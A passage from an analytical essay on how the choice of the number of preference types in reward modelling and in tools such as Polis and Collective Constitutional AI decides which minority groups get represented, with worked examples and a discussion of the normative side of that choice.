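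A minimum of 50 people equals a minimum of 5% only in a sample of 1,000. Among 200 annotators, 50 people would be 25%. The sixteen plain-language readers are 8%, so they meet the 5% minimum but not the 50-person minimum. *Evaluation and interpretation of latent class modelling strategies to characterise dietary trajectories* treats the 5% minimum as dependent on sample size and allows smaller classes in samples much larger than the usual minimum of 300 to 500. The threshold formulas support this, since the share they require also falls as the data grow.

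Researchers apply the convention loosely. Sorgente and colleagues found that only 41 of the 313 analyses considered class size when selecting a solution. Twenty-four gave a cut-off, 5% in 21 cases and 1% in three. In 54 analyses, or 17%, the final solution had at least one class below 5%, and the smallest class held 0.09% of the sample.

A concern about small classes can also override a selection criterion. *Leisure time patterns of children with and without disabilities* chose five classes, although BIC was even lower with six, because the improvement was levelling off and five classes were easier to interpret and avoided very small classes. The smallest of the five held 14.3% of the children, well above the 5% the paper cites as a minimum.

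### Pairwise calibration and the groups it can leave out

A developer can also choose a small set of reward functions by setting how much error to tolerate, and that tolerance implies a threshold. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for an ensemble, a weighted set of reward functions, that reproduces how annotators divide on each pair of responses. They don't sort annotators into types because, they argue, people's preferences depend too much on context for fixed groups to capture them.

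An ensemble is perfectly pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the reward functions that favour a response equals the fraction of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the reward functions that score A higher should hold 70% of the weight. Write p* for the fraction of annotators and p̂ for the weight. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ ε

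where the average runs over prompts and pairs of responses.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can achieve this approximately, however varied the population. For any ε, some ensemble of 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, is ε-pairwise calibrated. In the proof, k annotators are drawn at random, and each one's own reward function gets a weight of 1/k. Their split on any pair varies around the true split with a variance of p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average error over all possible draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one draw has an error no larger than that. Five reward functions can always bring the error down to 0.05, and 100 can bring it down to 0.0025.

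The proof shows that a good ensemble exists, but finding one can be hard. Halpern and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even with a single prompt and perfect knowledge of how annotators divide on every pair.

An ensemble can have a small average error and still leave out a whole group. Suppose a group makes up a share s of the population, and an ensemble matches everyone else perfectly but has no reward function for the group. For any pair of responses A and B, let r be the fraction of the others who prefer A, and let g be 1 if the group prefers A and 0 if it prefers B. The true fraction who prefer A is sg + (1 − s)r, but the ensemble predicts r. The difference is s(g − r), which is at most s in absolute value, so the average squared error is at most s². It reaches s² only if, on every pair, the others are unanimous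 and the group disagrees with them.

With a tolerance of 0.0025, a developer can therefore omit any group of up to 5%, however consistently it dissents. The developer can omit a larger group if it dissents only occasionally. If the plain-language readers, at 8%, disagreed with everyone else on 15% of the comparisons and agreed on the rest, omitting them would use up 0.15 × 0.08², or about 0.001, of the tolerance.

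The theorem guarantees an error of 0.05 for five reward functions, and at that error the share of the population that can be omitted rises to 22%. The random draws in the proof show how a group can be missed, since five annotators drawn from the population would include no plain-language reader about two times in three. Both omission figures are worst cases, and a population with three sharply defined types could be matched exactly with three reward functions.

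Halpern and colleagues also prove a theorem about deliberately removing unusual reward functions, because they worry that a well-calibrated ensemble could contain extreme viewpoints that most annotators would strongly reject. They give each reward function a disagreement score, the probability that it ranks a random pair differently from a random annotator. A reward function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest achievable score, plus an allowance γ. They prove that if an ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated, β is at least 2 and γ is (β + 1)√ε, then outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. Removing them leaves an ensemble whose error is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

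The theorem can apply to an ordinary minority. Take the extreme case in which 92% of annotators agree on every pair and 8% always dissent. An ensemble of two reward functions with weights of 0.92 and 0.08 is perfectly calibrated, so ε and γ are both zero. The majority's reward function has a disagreement score of 0.08, the lowest possible, and the minority's has a score of 0.92. With β = 11, the cut-off is 0.88, so the minority's reward function is an outlier. By the theorem, removing it leaves an error of at most 0.01, and the actual error is 0.0064.

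The score measures distance from the population, so it would be the same whether the minority in this case wanted plain English or abuse. A developer who wants to exclude harmful preferences therefore needs another test.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build their ensembles one reward model at a time, fitting each new model to the error the existing ones leave. They tested this on four datasets with up to eight reward models. Ensembles of two to four matched how annotators were divided better than any single deterministic reward model could, and the gains tapered off at around six.

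These results are good evidence that a few reward functions capture much of the disagreement in such data. They are weaker evidence about groups of 8%, partly because each pair had few judges, about four on average in one of the datasets. With four judges and a true division of 92 to 8, sampling noise adds an expected squared error of 0.018, nearly three times the error from omitting the group from the ensemble.

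### When a small group has a type but too little data

A developer could avoid every threshold described so far by declaring that a group has its own type, but that group's reward model might be poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examined this problem in MaxMin-RLHF, which fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons. When they repeated MaxMin-RLHF's small film-review experiment with different minority shares, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data to reach rough parity with the majority.

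An alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, uses comparisons from all groups to learn one matrix that turns the features of a response into a small number of traits. Each group has its own weights on those traits. If the majority and the minority both value correct answers, for example, the majority's comparisons also help the model recognize correct answers when it scores responses for the minority.

The main experiments used simulated groups whose membership the researchers knew. In the film-review task, the majority wanted concise reviews, while the minority wanted positive ones and cared less about length. In the school mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions, while the minority mainly wanted elaborate, step-by-step ones. Both groups gave some weight to correctness. The table gives the minority's average score for the trained language model's responses.

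| Minority share | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained on the groups' true reward functions scored 0.808 on the film reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics. Sharing helped the minority at every proportion tested on the film reviews, but only up to 10% on the mathematics. At 15% and 20%, separate reward models did better, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own loses something when its preferences have to be described in shared terms.

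In mathematics, however, the minority scored better under MaxMin-RLHF with 1% of the data than with 5% or 10%. Something besides the amount of data affected the outcome, perhaps chance differences between training runs, so I would not read an exact crossover point from the table.

A smaller test on dialogue shows that the minority's score can rise while the majority's score falls. With a minority of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's average fell from −0.119 to −0.329.

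Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the bound on the error in a group's reward function shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. Under SharedRep-RLHF, their bound shrinks with the square root of the number from all groups. This second bound seems too optimistic, because a group's own weights on the shared traits can be learned only from its own choices. Taken literally, the bound would give a group that had supplied one comparison as good a guarantee as a group that had supplied thousands.

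### Lowering the threshold without inventing groups

The threshold formulas suggest several ways to help a small group qualify. The most direct is oversampling, recruiting more members of the group than its share of the population warrants. If 47 of the 200 annotators were plain-language readers, instead of 16, even the stricter version of BIC would give them their own type. The developer would then need to correct the type's weight, because the fitted model would put the group at about 23% of the population instead of 8%. Oversampling also works only for groups the developer can identify before collecting data, and one attraction of inferring types from choices is that it might find groups nobody had thought of.

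Sharing traits between groups lowers p. If 16 shared traits described everyone's preferences, a new type would need 16 parameters instead of 51, namely its share and 15 free weights (the 16 weights sum to one). With 10,000 comparisons and the same D, the threshold would fall to 1.6% under AIC and 7.4% under BIC, just low enough for the sixteen readers. But D would stay the same only if the shared traits included something like plainness of wording, which the model might never learn from data with few plain-language readers.

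Partial pooling makes a group's separate representation a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. The developer estimates the group's preferences from its own choices, then pulls the estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has less data. Suppose the developer gives the overall average the weight of 20 comparisons. If the plain-language readers have made only 20 relevant comparisons and picked the plain answer in 90% of them, the pooled estimate is halfway between 90% and the overall average of 35%, or about 62%. After 200 comparisons at the same rate, it is 85%.

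*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends partial pooling for sparse groups, provided that researchers state their assumptions about how similar the groups are. These assumptions matter most for a small group that is very different from the majority, because pooling will make it look more similar than it is.

All these methods make it easier to admit a real group, and some also make it easier to admit a false one. Fitting 50 extra weights to a random set of annotators raises log L by about 25 nats on average, even if the set has no distinct preferences. AIC's penalty of 51 is usually enough to exclude such a set if it was chosen in advance. But a mixture model searches many groupings for one that fits well, and the best of many accidental groupings can gain far more than 25 nats. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* cites a simulation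 study of a related clustering method in which fit indices, including BIC, found the correct number of clusters only 42% of the time with 1,000 observations.

Collecting more comparisons from the same people can lead to a different mistake. In the example with 100,000 comparisons, six annotators were enough to get their own type under BIC. Each would have judged 500 pairs, so the developer could be confident that those six people differed from the rest. But the developer still wouldn't know whether they represented a wider group of users or were just six people with unusual tastes.

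A type can also reflect a real difference between annotators and still be misleading. Tutorials on latent class analysis warn of a "salsa effect", in which the classes differ only in degree, like mild, medium and hot salsa. For example, a small third type of annotator might want even more detail than the "detailed" type does. A developer who took this type for a distinct kind of person would be mistaking part of a continuous scale for a separate category.

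*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests checking whether inferred types are stable under resampling and whether they predict answers to new questions. It also recommends including questions that different groups answer alike, because a model that produces false differences there is amplifying stereotypes. A strict resampling check fits the types on half of the annotators and tests them, unchanged, on the other half. Sorgente and colleagues found that only 12 of the 313 latent class analyses split the sample to validate their classes. The check works least well for small groups. Splitting the 200 annotators would leave about eight plain-language readers in each half, who together would supply 400 comparisons, fewer than the 510 required under AIC.

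## How splitting or merging types changes each group's influence

A group that passes the threshold share gets its own type, but the aggregation rule determines how much influence that type has. Splitting a type in two doesn't change the decision under some rules, but under others it can reverse the decision even though nobody has changed their mind.

### One set of opinions under four rules

Suppose 1,000 people fall into three groups: A with 600 members, B with 300 and C with 100. A developer has to adopt one of two statements about how an AI system should behave. Statement 1 has 90% approval in A, 80% in B and 5% in C. Statement 2 has 60% approval in each group. The developer can treat B and C as one type or as two.

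If B and C form one type, it has 400 members. On statement 1, 240 people from B and five from C approve, so the type's approval rate is 245/400, or 61.25%. C's near-unanimous opposition lowers the rate only moderately, and a majority of the type still approves.

The developer could combine the types' approval rates in any of these ways:

- Population weighting averages the rates, giving each type a weight equal to its share of the people.
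- Equal weighting averages them with the same weight for every type.
- The worst-off rule, which MaxMin-RLHF uses in training, takes the lowest rate in any type.
- The product rule multiplies the rates together.

| Rule | Types | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population weighting | A, B+C | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.6125 = 0.785 | 0.60 | Statement 1 |
| Population weighting | A, B, C | 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.785 | 0.60 | Statement 1 |
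| Equal weighting | A, B+C | (0.90 + 0.6125) / 2 = 0.756 | 0.60 | Statement 1 |
| Equal weighting | A, B, C | (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.583 | 0.60 | Statement 2 |
| Worst-off rule | A, B+C | 0.6125 | 0.60 | Statement 1 |
| Worst-off rule | A, B, C | 0.05 | 0.60 | Statement 2 |
| Product rule | A, B+C | 0.90 × 0.6125 = 0.551 | 0.60² = 0.36 | Statement 1 |
| Product rule | A, B, C | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.036 | 0.60³ = 0.216 | Statement 2 |

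With two types, all four rules select statement 1, but with three, only population weighting does. Its result doesn't change because it amounts to counting the people who approve of each statement, and 785 people approve of statement 1 however the developer groups them.

Statement 2 has 55 more supporters in C than statement 1 has, but 180 fewer in A and 60 fewer in B. A developer who moves from two types to three under any of the other rules therefore adopts a statement with 185 fewer supporters overall, but avoids one that 95% of C don't approve of.

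With three types, the rules also differ in how easily C can block statement 1. Under equal weighting, statement 1 would win if more than 10% of C approved of it. Under the product rule it would need more than 30%, and under the worst-off rule more than 60%. These thresholds don't depend on C's size, so C could block statement 1 just as easily with ten members instead of 100, as long as it still had its own type. Under population weighting, C can't block it at all, because the supporters in A and B make up 78% of the population.

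So a group's influence can jump as it crosses the threshold share. Under equal weighting, the merged type of B and C has half the total weight, and C makes up a quarter of that type, so C has 12.5% of the total. When C gets its own type, its weight rises to 33.3%, while A's falls from 50% to 33.3%. B's weight also falls slightly, from 37.5% to 33.3%, because B no longer benefits from being counted with C.

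The outcome depends on how the groups are divided into types as well as on K. If A and B form one type and C the other, statement 1 has approval rates of 86.7% and 5%, and it loses under every rule except population weighting. If A and C form one type and B the other, the rates are 77.9% and 80%, and statement 1 wins under all four rules. A clustering method that saw only these two statements would probably put A with B. A method with more data would put B with C only if they agreed on most other questions. The merged type might then summarize their opinions well in general but badly on statement 1.

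Some public consultations already use the worst-off rule. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process in which people answer policy questions and the organisers rank the answers by "max-min bridging agreement", which favours answers that even the least supportive group agrees with relatively strongly. GPT-4 then drafts policy clauses from those answers.

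Under this rule, adding a group can lower a response's score but never raise it. Part of the drop can be noise, as with the worst-served cluster in the film test. If 60% of every group truly agree with a response, and 25 people from each group vote on it, the lowest observed agreement rate will average about 55% with two groups and about 45% with ten.

### Duplicate types and cloned candidates

In the example, splitting B from C revealed a real disagreement, but under equal weighting, even a split that reveals no disagreement can change the result. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani point out that a perspective can gain influence by being counted as two perspectives, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

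Start with three types and equal weighting, so that statement 2 wins. Now divide A at random into two types of 300 people, each with the same 90% approval of statement 1. The average for statement 1 becomes

(0.90 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.6625

and it beats statement 2 again. The people in A now have half the total weight instead of a third. A selection criterion ought to reject a random split like this one, but mixture models do sometimes split a true cluster in two, as Chaumeny and colleagues found with the mouse cells.

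The product rule has the same weakness, though it is harder to exploit here. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum in which every type counts equally, so two copies of A again count twice. But C's opposition lowers the product so much that A would have to be split into six identical types before statement 1 won. Exact duplicates don't affect the worst-off rule, because copying a type leaves the lowest rate unchanged. They don't affect population weighting either, because the copies share the original's weight.

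Voting theorists have studied a similar problem among candidates. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a school election for class treasurer. Tideman was running against Michelle and nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte, to split her support. Tideman received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's supporters all preferred Michelle to Tideman, Michelle would have won without Charlotte on the ballot.

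Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any two of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether a member of the set wins or whether any particular outsider wins. Choosing the candidate with the most first-choice votes fails this test, as it did in Michelle's election.

The parallel with preference types is useful but inexact, because clones are options that people vote on and types are groups of voters. Under equal weighting, splitting A is more like giving one voter a second ballot than like adding a candidate. Splitting therefore helps A, whereas having a clone on the ballot hurt Michelle in the school election. A closer analogue of Tideman's criterion for types would require that dividing a type into parts with identical preferences never change the decision. Population weighting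 and the worst-off rule meet that requirement, but equal weighting and the product rule do not.

Even an aggregation rule that is safe against duplicate types can depend on K, the number of types. Groups B and C are not duplicates, and splitting them into separate types changes the worst-off rule's answer. A developer who chooses a rule that is safe against duplicates would still have to decide whether groups that differ a little should count as one type.

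Tideman's criterion does apply directly to the responses that a reward model ranks. With unlimited data, a single reward model ranks them by Borda score, and Tideman notes that the Borda rule favours a candidate when a near-copy stands just below it on every ballot. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response X to response Y, so X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4. Then suppose the data also includes a slightly worse version of Y that everyone ranks immediately below the original. X still wins 60% of its comparisons, so its score stays at 0.6. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and all of its comparisons with the copy, so its score rises to 0.7 and it overtakes X. The mix of responses in the data can therefore change which response ranks highest even when K = 1 and there are no types to split.

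### When population weighting also depends on K

Population weighting does not always make the choice of K harmless. The totals in the table are equal because the merged type's approval rate is exactly the average of B's and C's rates, weighted by their numbers. If the merged rate misstates that average, the total changes.

Uneven participation can cause this. Suppose all 100 members of C vote on statement 1, but only 100 of the 300 members of B do. With separate types, B's rate is still 80% and the population total is still 0.785. If the developer merges the types and pools their votes, 85 of 200 votes are approvals, so the merged rate is 42.5% and the total falls to 0.71. Statement 1 still wins, but a drop like this could change the result of a closer contest.

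The reward model itself can also cause a distortion. A developer who trains a language model usually averages reward scores, not approval rates, and reward scores are a nonlinear function of approval rates. Suppose a type's score for a statement is the log-odds of its approval rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), as it would be in a Bradley-Terry model that compared the statement with a fixed alternative. Suppose also that 81.5% of every group approves of a new statement, statement 3. The population-weighted average scores are as follows.

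| Types | Statement 1 | Statement 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B+C | 1.50 | 1.48 | Statement 1 |
| A, B, C | 1.44 | 1.48 | Statement 3 |

C's strong opposition lowers the average more when C has its own reward function. Merging C with B hides some of that strength, for the same reason that a single reward model hardly reflected how strongly the plain-language readers felt. The choice of K can therefore change the winner under population weighting too. The difference here is small, though, and statement 3 had to be chosen to fall in a narrow gap.

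Raising K from two to three in a fitted model doesn't necessarily split one type and leave the other alone. The fitting procedure sorts everyone again, so some members of A may end up with B. Wu and Bodhwani therefore say that population weighting estimates how common each view is only when the components form a justified division of the population and the weights match that division. They add that protecting minorities, recovering population frequencies and improving the welfare of the worst-off group may each justify a different rule.

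Population weighting is stable because opposite errors about different groups can cancel out, but this can also hide those errors. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% of members choose some option. A model that swapped the two figures would match the overall rate of 50% while being wrong about both groups.

### How Polis forms opinion groups

Governments and campaigners already use software that sorts people into a small number of groups and then applies the product rule. One example is Polis, an open-source platform where participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. Polis doesn't train a reward model, but its groups raise the same question of how many to have. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software forms them.

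The software first builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some statements, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times, a cut-off that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

Next, principal component analysis reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, whose axes are the two directions along which participants' votes vary most. People who voted on few statements would cluster near the centre, because most of their row consists of averages. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre.

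Polis then uses K-means to group people by their positions on the map. It first forms 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data it sends to the display, and then combines these into two, three, four or five opinion groups. It computes the silhouette score for each of the four options and prefers the highest. The best number of groups can change back and forth as votes arrive, so Polis adopts a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row.

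The three-group example shows how this procedure could merge B with C. Suppose that two members of the same group are 2 units apart on the map, on average. A is 10 units from B and 13 from C, and B and C are 3 apart. With B and C merged, the average silhouette score is 0.80. With three groups it is 0.61, because members of B and C are nearly as close to each other's groups as to their own. Polis would choose the two-group solution, and statement 1 would win. The silhouette score summarises positions on the whole map, so it doesn't reflect that separating C would reverse the result for a particular statement.

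Once it has the groups, Polis can rank statements by what its developers call group-informed or group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability that a random member agrees with the statement:

P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half for a group that hasn't voted and keep a few votes from having too much effect. If only two members of a group have voted and both agreed, the estimate is 0.75.

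The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that maintains Polis, intends the product to prevent a tyranny of the majority. It explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that a single small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low, even if every other group supports it unanimously. C has this protection with three types but not with two. The organisation also acknowledges there that the measure "can vary significantly" with the choice of opinion groups, and concludes that the clustering algorithm needs to be chosen carefully.

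The Computational Democracy Project says in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one right way to detect opinion groups, and defends K-means as limited but predictable and easy to interpret. Its *Opinion Group* adds that a group need not come from an algorithm and could be defined by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. The number of groups can also depend on the procedure. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the groups from the final votes and got a different number in 42 of 112 conversations.

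A 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether and how to regulate Uber shows what the map can leave out. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and Small and colleagues analysed the votes of 1,238 of them on 98 statements. Polis found two groups, one favourable to Uber and one opposed. The main direction of the map, which accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, separated them clearly. The second direction accounted for 6.2% and seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation. The other 72% of the variation did not appear on the map, so no choice of K would have revealed a group whose members differed from everyone else only in those respects.

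Most participants favoured regulation, and statements about fair rules and liability insurance had broad support in both groups. The strongest opponents of regulation tended to be firmly for or against Uber, so they were probably divided between the two groups. If Polis had grouped them separately, statements in favour of regulation would have needed their approval to score well. That might not have improved the consultation, because the two existing groups matched a conflict that everyone involved recognised, and part of the purpose was to find what both sides could accept.

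### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to choose principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults, selected to be representative by age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

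Polis's standard method produced two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took them from the top, down to a score of about 0.723, to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic had written for its own models. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and trained a model on the result. In this kind of training, a grader model compares pairs of responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. The opinion groups therefore influenced which responses the training rewarded, although neither group had its own reward model.

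With two groups, a score of 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in each, because neither factor can exceed 1. If both groups agree at the same rate, that rate must be just over 85%. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* gives two examples of statements that failed for lack of agreement across the groups. One would have had the AI put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare.

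A third group could have changed which statements were selected. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, and is selected. Another statement, with 84% agreement throughout both groups, scores 0.71 and narrowly misses selection. Now suppose the first statement has only 20% agreement among a fifth of the second group and 95% among the rest. If that fifth became a third group, the first statement would score 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.18, and the second would score 0.84³, or 0.59. The second statement might then be selected instead of the first.

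Because the researchers fixed the number of ideas and not the minimum score, a third group would have changed the ranking of statements rather than simply shortening the list. Splitting a group never raises a statement's product (leaving aside the small effect of the added 1 and 2), so a fixed cut-off of 0.723 would have become stricter. To meet it, three groups that agreed equally would each have needed about 90% agreement. With the number of ideas fixed, the cut-off would have fallen instead, and statements with even support would have moved above statements that the new group opposed.

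A statement could score high enough to pass with nearly 15% of the participants against it, spread evenly between the two groups. If those people also agreed with one another on many other questions, they would be a larger minority than C, and giving them their own group would have pushed the statement's score close to zero.

Huang and colleagues found little polarisation, which is evidence against a large hidden conflict but doesn't rule out a small one. They scored each statement as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, and the median score was 0.25. If nobody passed, that means about seven people in eight took the same side. The score doesn't show whether the same eighth dissented each time. If they did, they might deserve their own group, but if different people dissented on each statement, there would be no group to find.

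There was also good reason not to use many groups. Even if every vote had fallen on the 275 remaining statements, each statement would have received only about 139 votes. A group with a tenth of the participants would then have cast about 14 votes per statement, and an estimate of 85% agreement from 14 votes has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. With a third factor that noisy, chance would have determined whether many statements near the cut-off passed it.

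It is also unclear whether a different selection would have changed the model much. The public constitution and Anthropic's own shared only about half their concepts, yet models trained on them did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. The clearest measured difference was that the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Replacing a few principles near the cut-off would probably have had a smaller effect on such tests, though it could have mattered a great deal for the questions those principles covered.

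Huang and colleagues report results for only two groups, so they did not test whether three, four or five would have changed the constitution. They discuss other ways to build it, such as using a different cut-off or giving more weight to statements with more consensus, but leave sensitivity analyses to future work. Anthropic's list of the subjective judgements in the project includes the choice of Polis, the seed statements and the moderation rules, but not the number of opinion groups. The researchers published the anonymised votes and their code, so anyone could repeat the selection with a different number of groups and see which principles change.

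## Why the choice is said to be partly normative

If K affected only how well a model predicts, a developer could leave it to a selection criterion. The argument that more is at stake has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Within some range, the data do not single out one K.
2. The values of K in that range differ in whose preferences shape the system.
3. Nobody can justify a choice between options that differ in this way without some judgement about what people are owed.
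4. So the choice of K is partly normative.

The premises of this argument come from different authors. Hennig's work on clustering supports the first, as does the film test, where every K from 5 to 25 gave about the same accuracy. The Computational Democracy Project comes close to the second when it acknowledges that its consensus measure can vary a lot with the choice of opinion groups. Gârbacea (2026) comes closest to the third in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values. Gârbacea bases this on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. But the theorem concerns rankings and reward models use continuous scores, so it motivates the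 claim without proving it, as Gârbacea concedes.

The third premise has a simpler defence. Suppose two types and three predict equally well overall, but the eight plain-language readers get answers they can easily follow only with three. A developer who picks two needs a reason for accepting the readers' loss, such as the cost of another reward model. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what the developer owes the readers, and more comparisons won't settle that. A developer can pick two out of habit, without making any judgement, but then couldn't justify the choice to a reader who asked about it.

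The choice is called only partly normative because much of it depends on statistics. Data can rule out values of K that predict badly or produce types that don't reappear in a second sample, and measurement is needed to find out how each remaining value affects each group. In some cases, the choice has no normative part. If annotators fall into two opposed camps with nobody in between, the range contains only K = 2 and the first premise fails. If every group fares equally well at K = 5 and K = 25, the second premise fails. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each dataset and each use.

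The argument would hold even if the data determined the number of types. Suppose the data showed exactly three. The developer could still merge two of them to save money, and would have to justify doing so, because knowing that a group exists doesn't settle whether to give it its own reward function. When the data leave the number open, the only difference is that the developer can't defend the choice by saying the data determined it.

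### How much evidence a new type needs

Philosophers of science have a more general argument about value judgements in research, based on inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists must decide that the evidence is strong enough before they accept a hypothesis, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

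In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they test any hypothesis, such as how to classify an ambiguous observation. Her main case was research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risks overstating the danger, while leaving them out risks understating it.

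Developers also make normative choices earlier, when they collect preference data. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model for people with differing preferences. They found that on a large dataset of image comparisons, it could beat the best earlier model even with one preference type (K = 1). They suggest that such datasets contain little disagreement because the people who collected them gave annotators strict rubrics. A developer who writes a rubric to reduce noise may therefore remove a group's preferences before anyone chooses K.

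A developer who is considering a third type can make two mistakes, inventing a group that doesn't exist or missing one that does. Let q be the probability that the third type reflects a real group, F the cost of inventing a false one and M the cost of missing a real one. Adding the type has the lower expected cost when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which means

q > F / (F + M)

If missing a real group is four times as bad as inventing one, the developer should add the type whenever q, the probability that the group exists, exceeds 0.2. If inventing a group is four times as bad as missing one, q must exceed 0.8. Two developers who agree that q is 0.5 can therefore reasonably choose different values of K, the number of types.

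The harm from inventing or missing a type depends on how the developer will use the types. If users get the model for the type that suits them and can switch, an invented type does little harm beyond giving some people a slightly worse model. If the developer weights the types equally to choose a single policy, an invented type can change the decision for everybody, as splitting group A at random did. The same evidence could therefore justify three types for routing users but only two for choosing a single policy. AIC and BIC don't account for this difference, so whatever the types are for, AIC's lower threshold accepts more false groups and BIC's higher one rejects more real ones.

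### Reporting probabilities and leaving the decision to others

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave decisions to the people who have to act. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions in which errors have different consequences, so no single standard of evidence could suit them all. On this view, an analyst would report the probabilities of two and three types and leave the choice to someone else.

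This is a sensible way to divide the work, and the contrast between routing and equal weighting supports it. But the choice is still partly normative, whoever makes it. Whoever receives the probabilities still has to decide how many reward functions to build. The developer could instead average the predictions of models with different K, weighted by the models' probabilities, but a group that has its own type only in the less probable models would then have less influence on the result.

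It is also hard to report the probabilities without making a choice that affects the groups. Rudner anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's and answered that settling on a probability is itself accepting a claim. A follower of Jeffrey can say that holding a degree of belief differs from accepting a claim about it, and I think that is right. In practice, though, the probability can depend heavily on the prior.

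Take the sixteen plain-language readers among 200 annotators, who made 800 comparisons and whose own type would raise the log-likelihood by 80 nats. Suppose the developer knows who they are, starts with even odds on whether they differ from everyone else, and expects their 50 feature weights to lie near everyone else's. Let m be the strength of that expectation, measured as the number of comparisons it is worth. In a standard approximation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a separate type is

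80 × 800/(800 + m) − 25 ln(1 + 800/m)

| Strength of the prior (m) | Log odds for a separate type |
|---|---|
| 1 comparison | −87 |
| 8 comparisons | −36 |
| 80 comparisons | +13 |
| 800 comparisons | +23 |

A weak prior spreads probability over so many possible sets of weights that it assigns little to the readers' actual weights. With m = 8 the odds are overwhelmingly against a separate type, and with m = 80 they are over 300,000 to one in favour. A developer could narrow the range by studying how much other groups differ from one another. Without such evidence, an analyst who reports one probability has made a seemingly technical choice that can decide whether the readers get a type.

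### Predictive accuracy as a neutral criterion

A developer who keeps the K that predicts best, whoever benefits, must still choose a definition of accuracy. Accuracy is objective once defined, but the possible definitions weight people differently. An average over comparisons gives someone who judged 500 pairs ten times the weight of someone who judged 50. The developer could instead average over people or over groups, or look only at the worst-predicted group. These definitions can lead to different choices of K.

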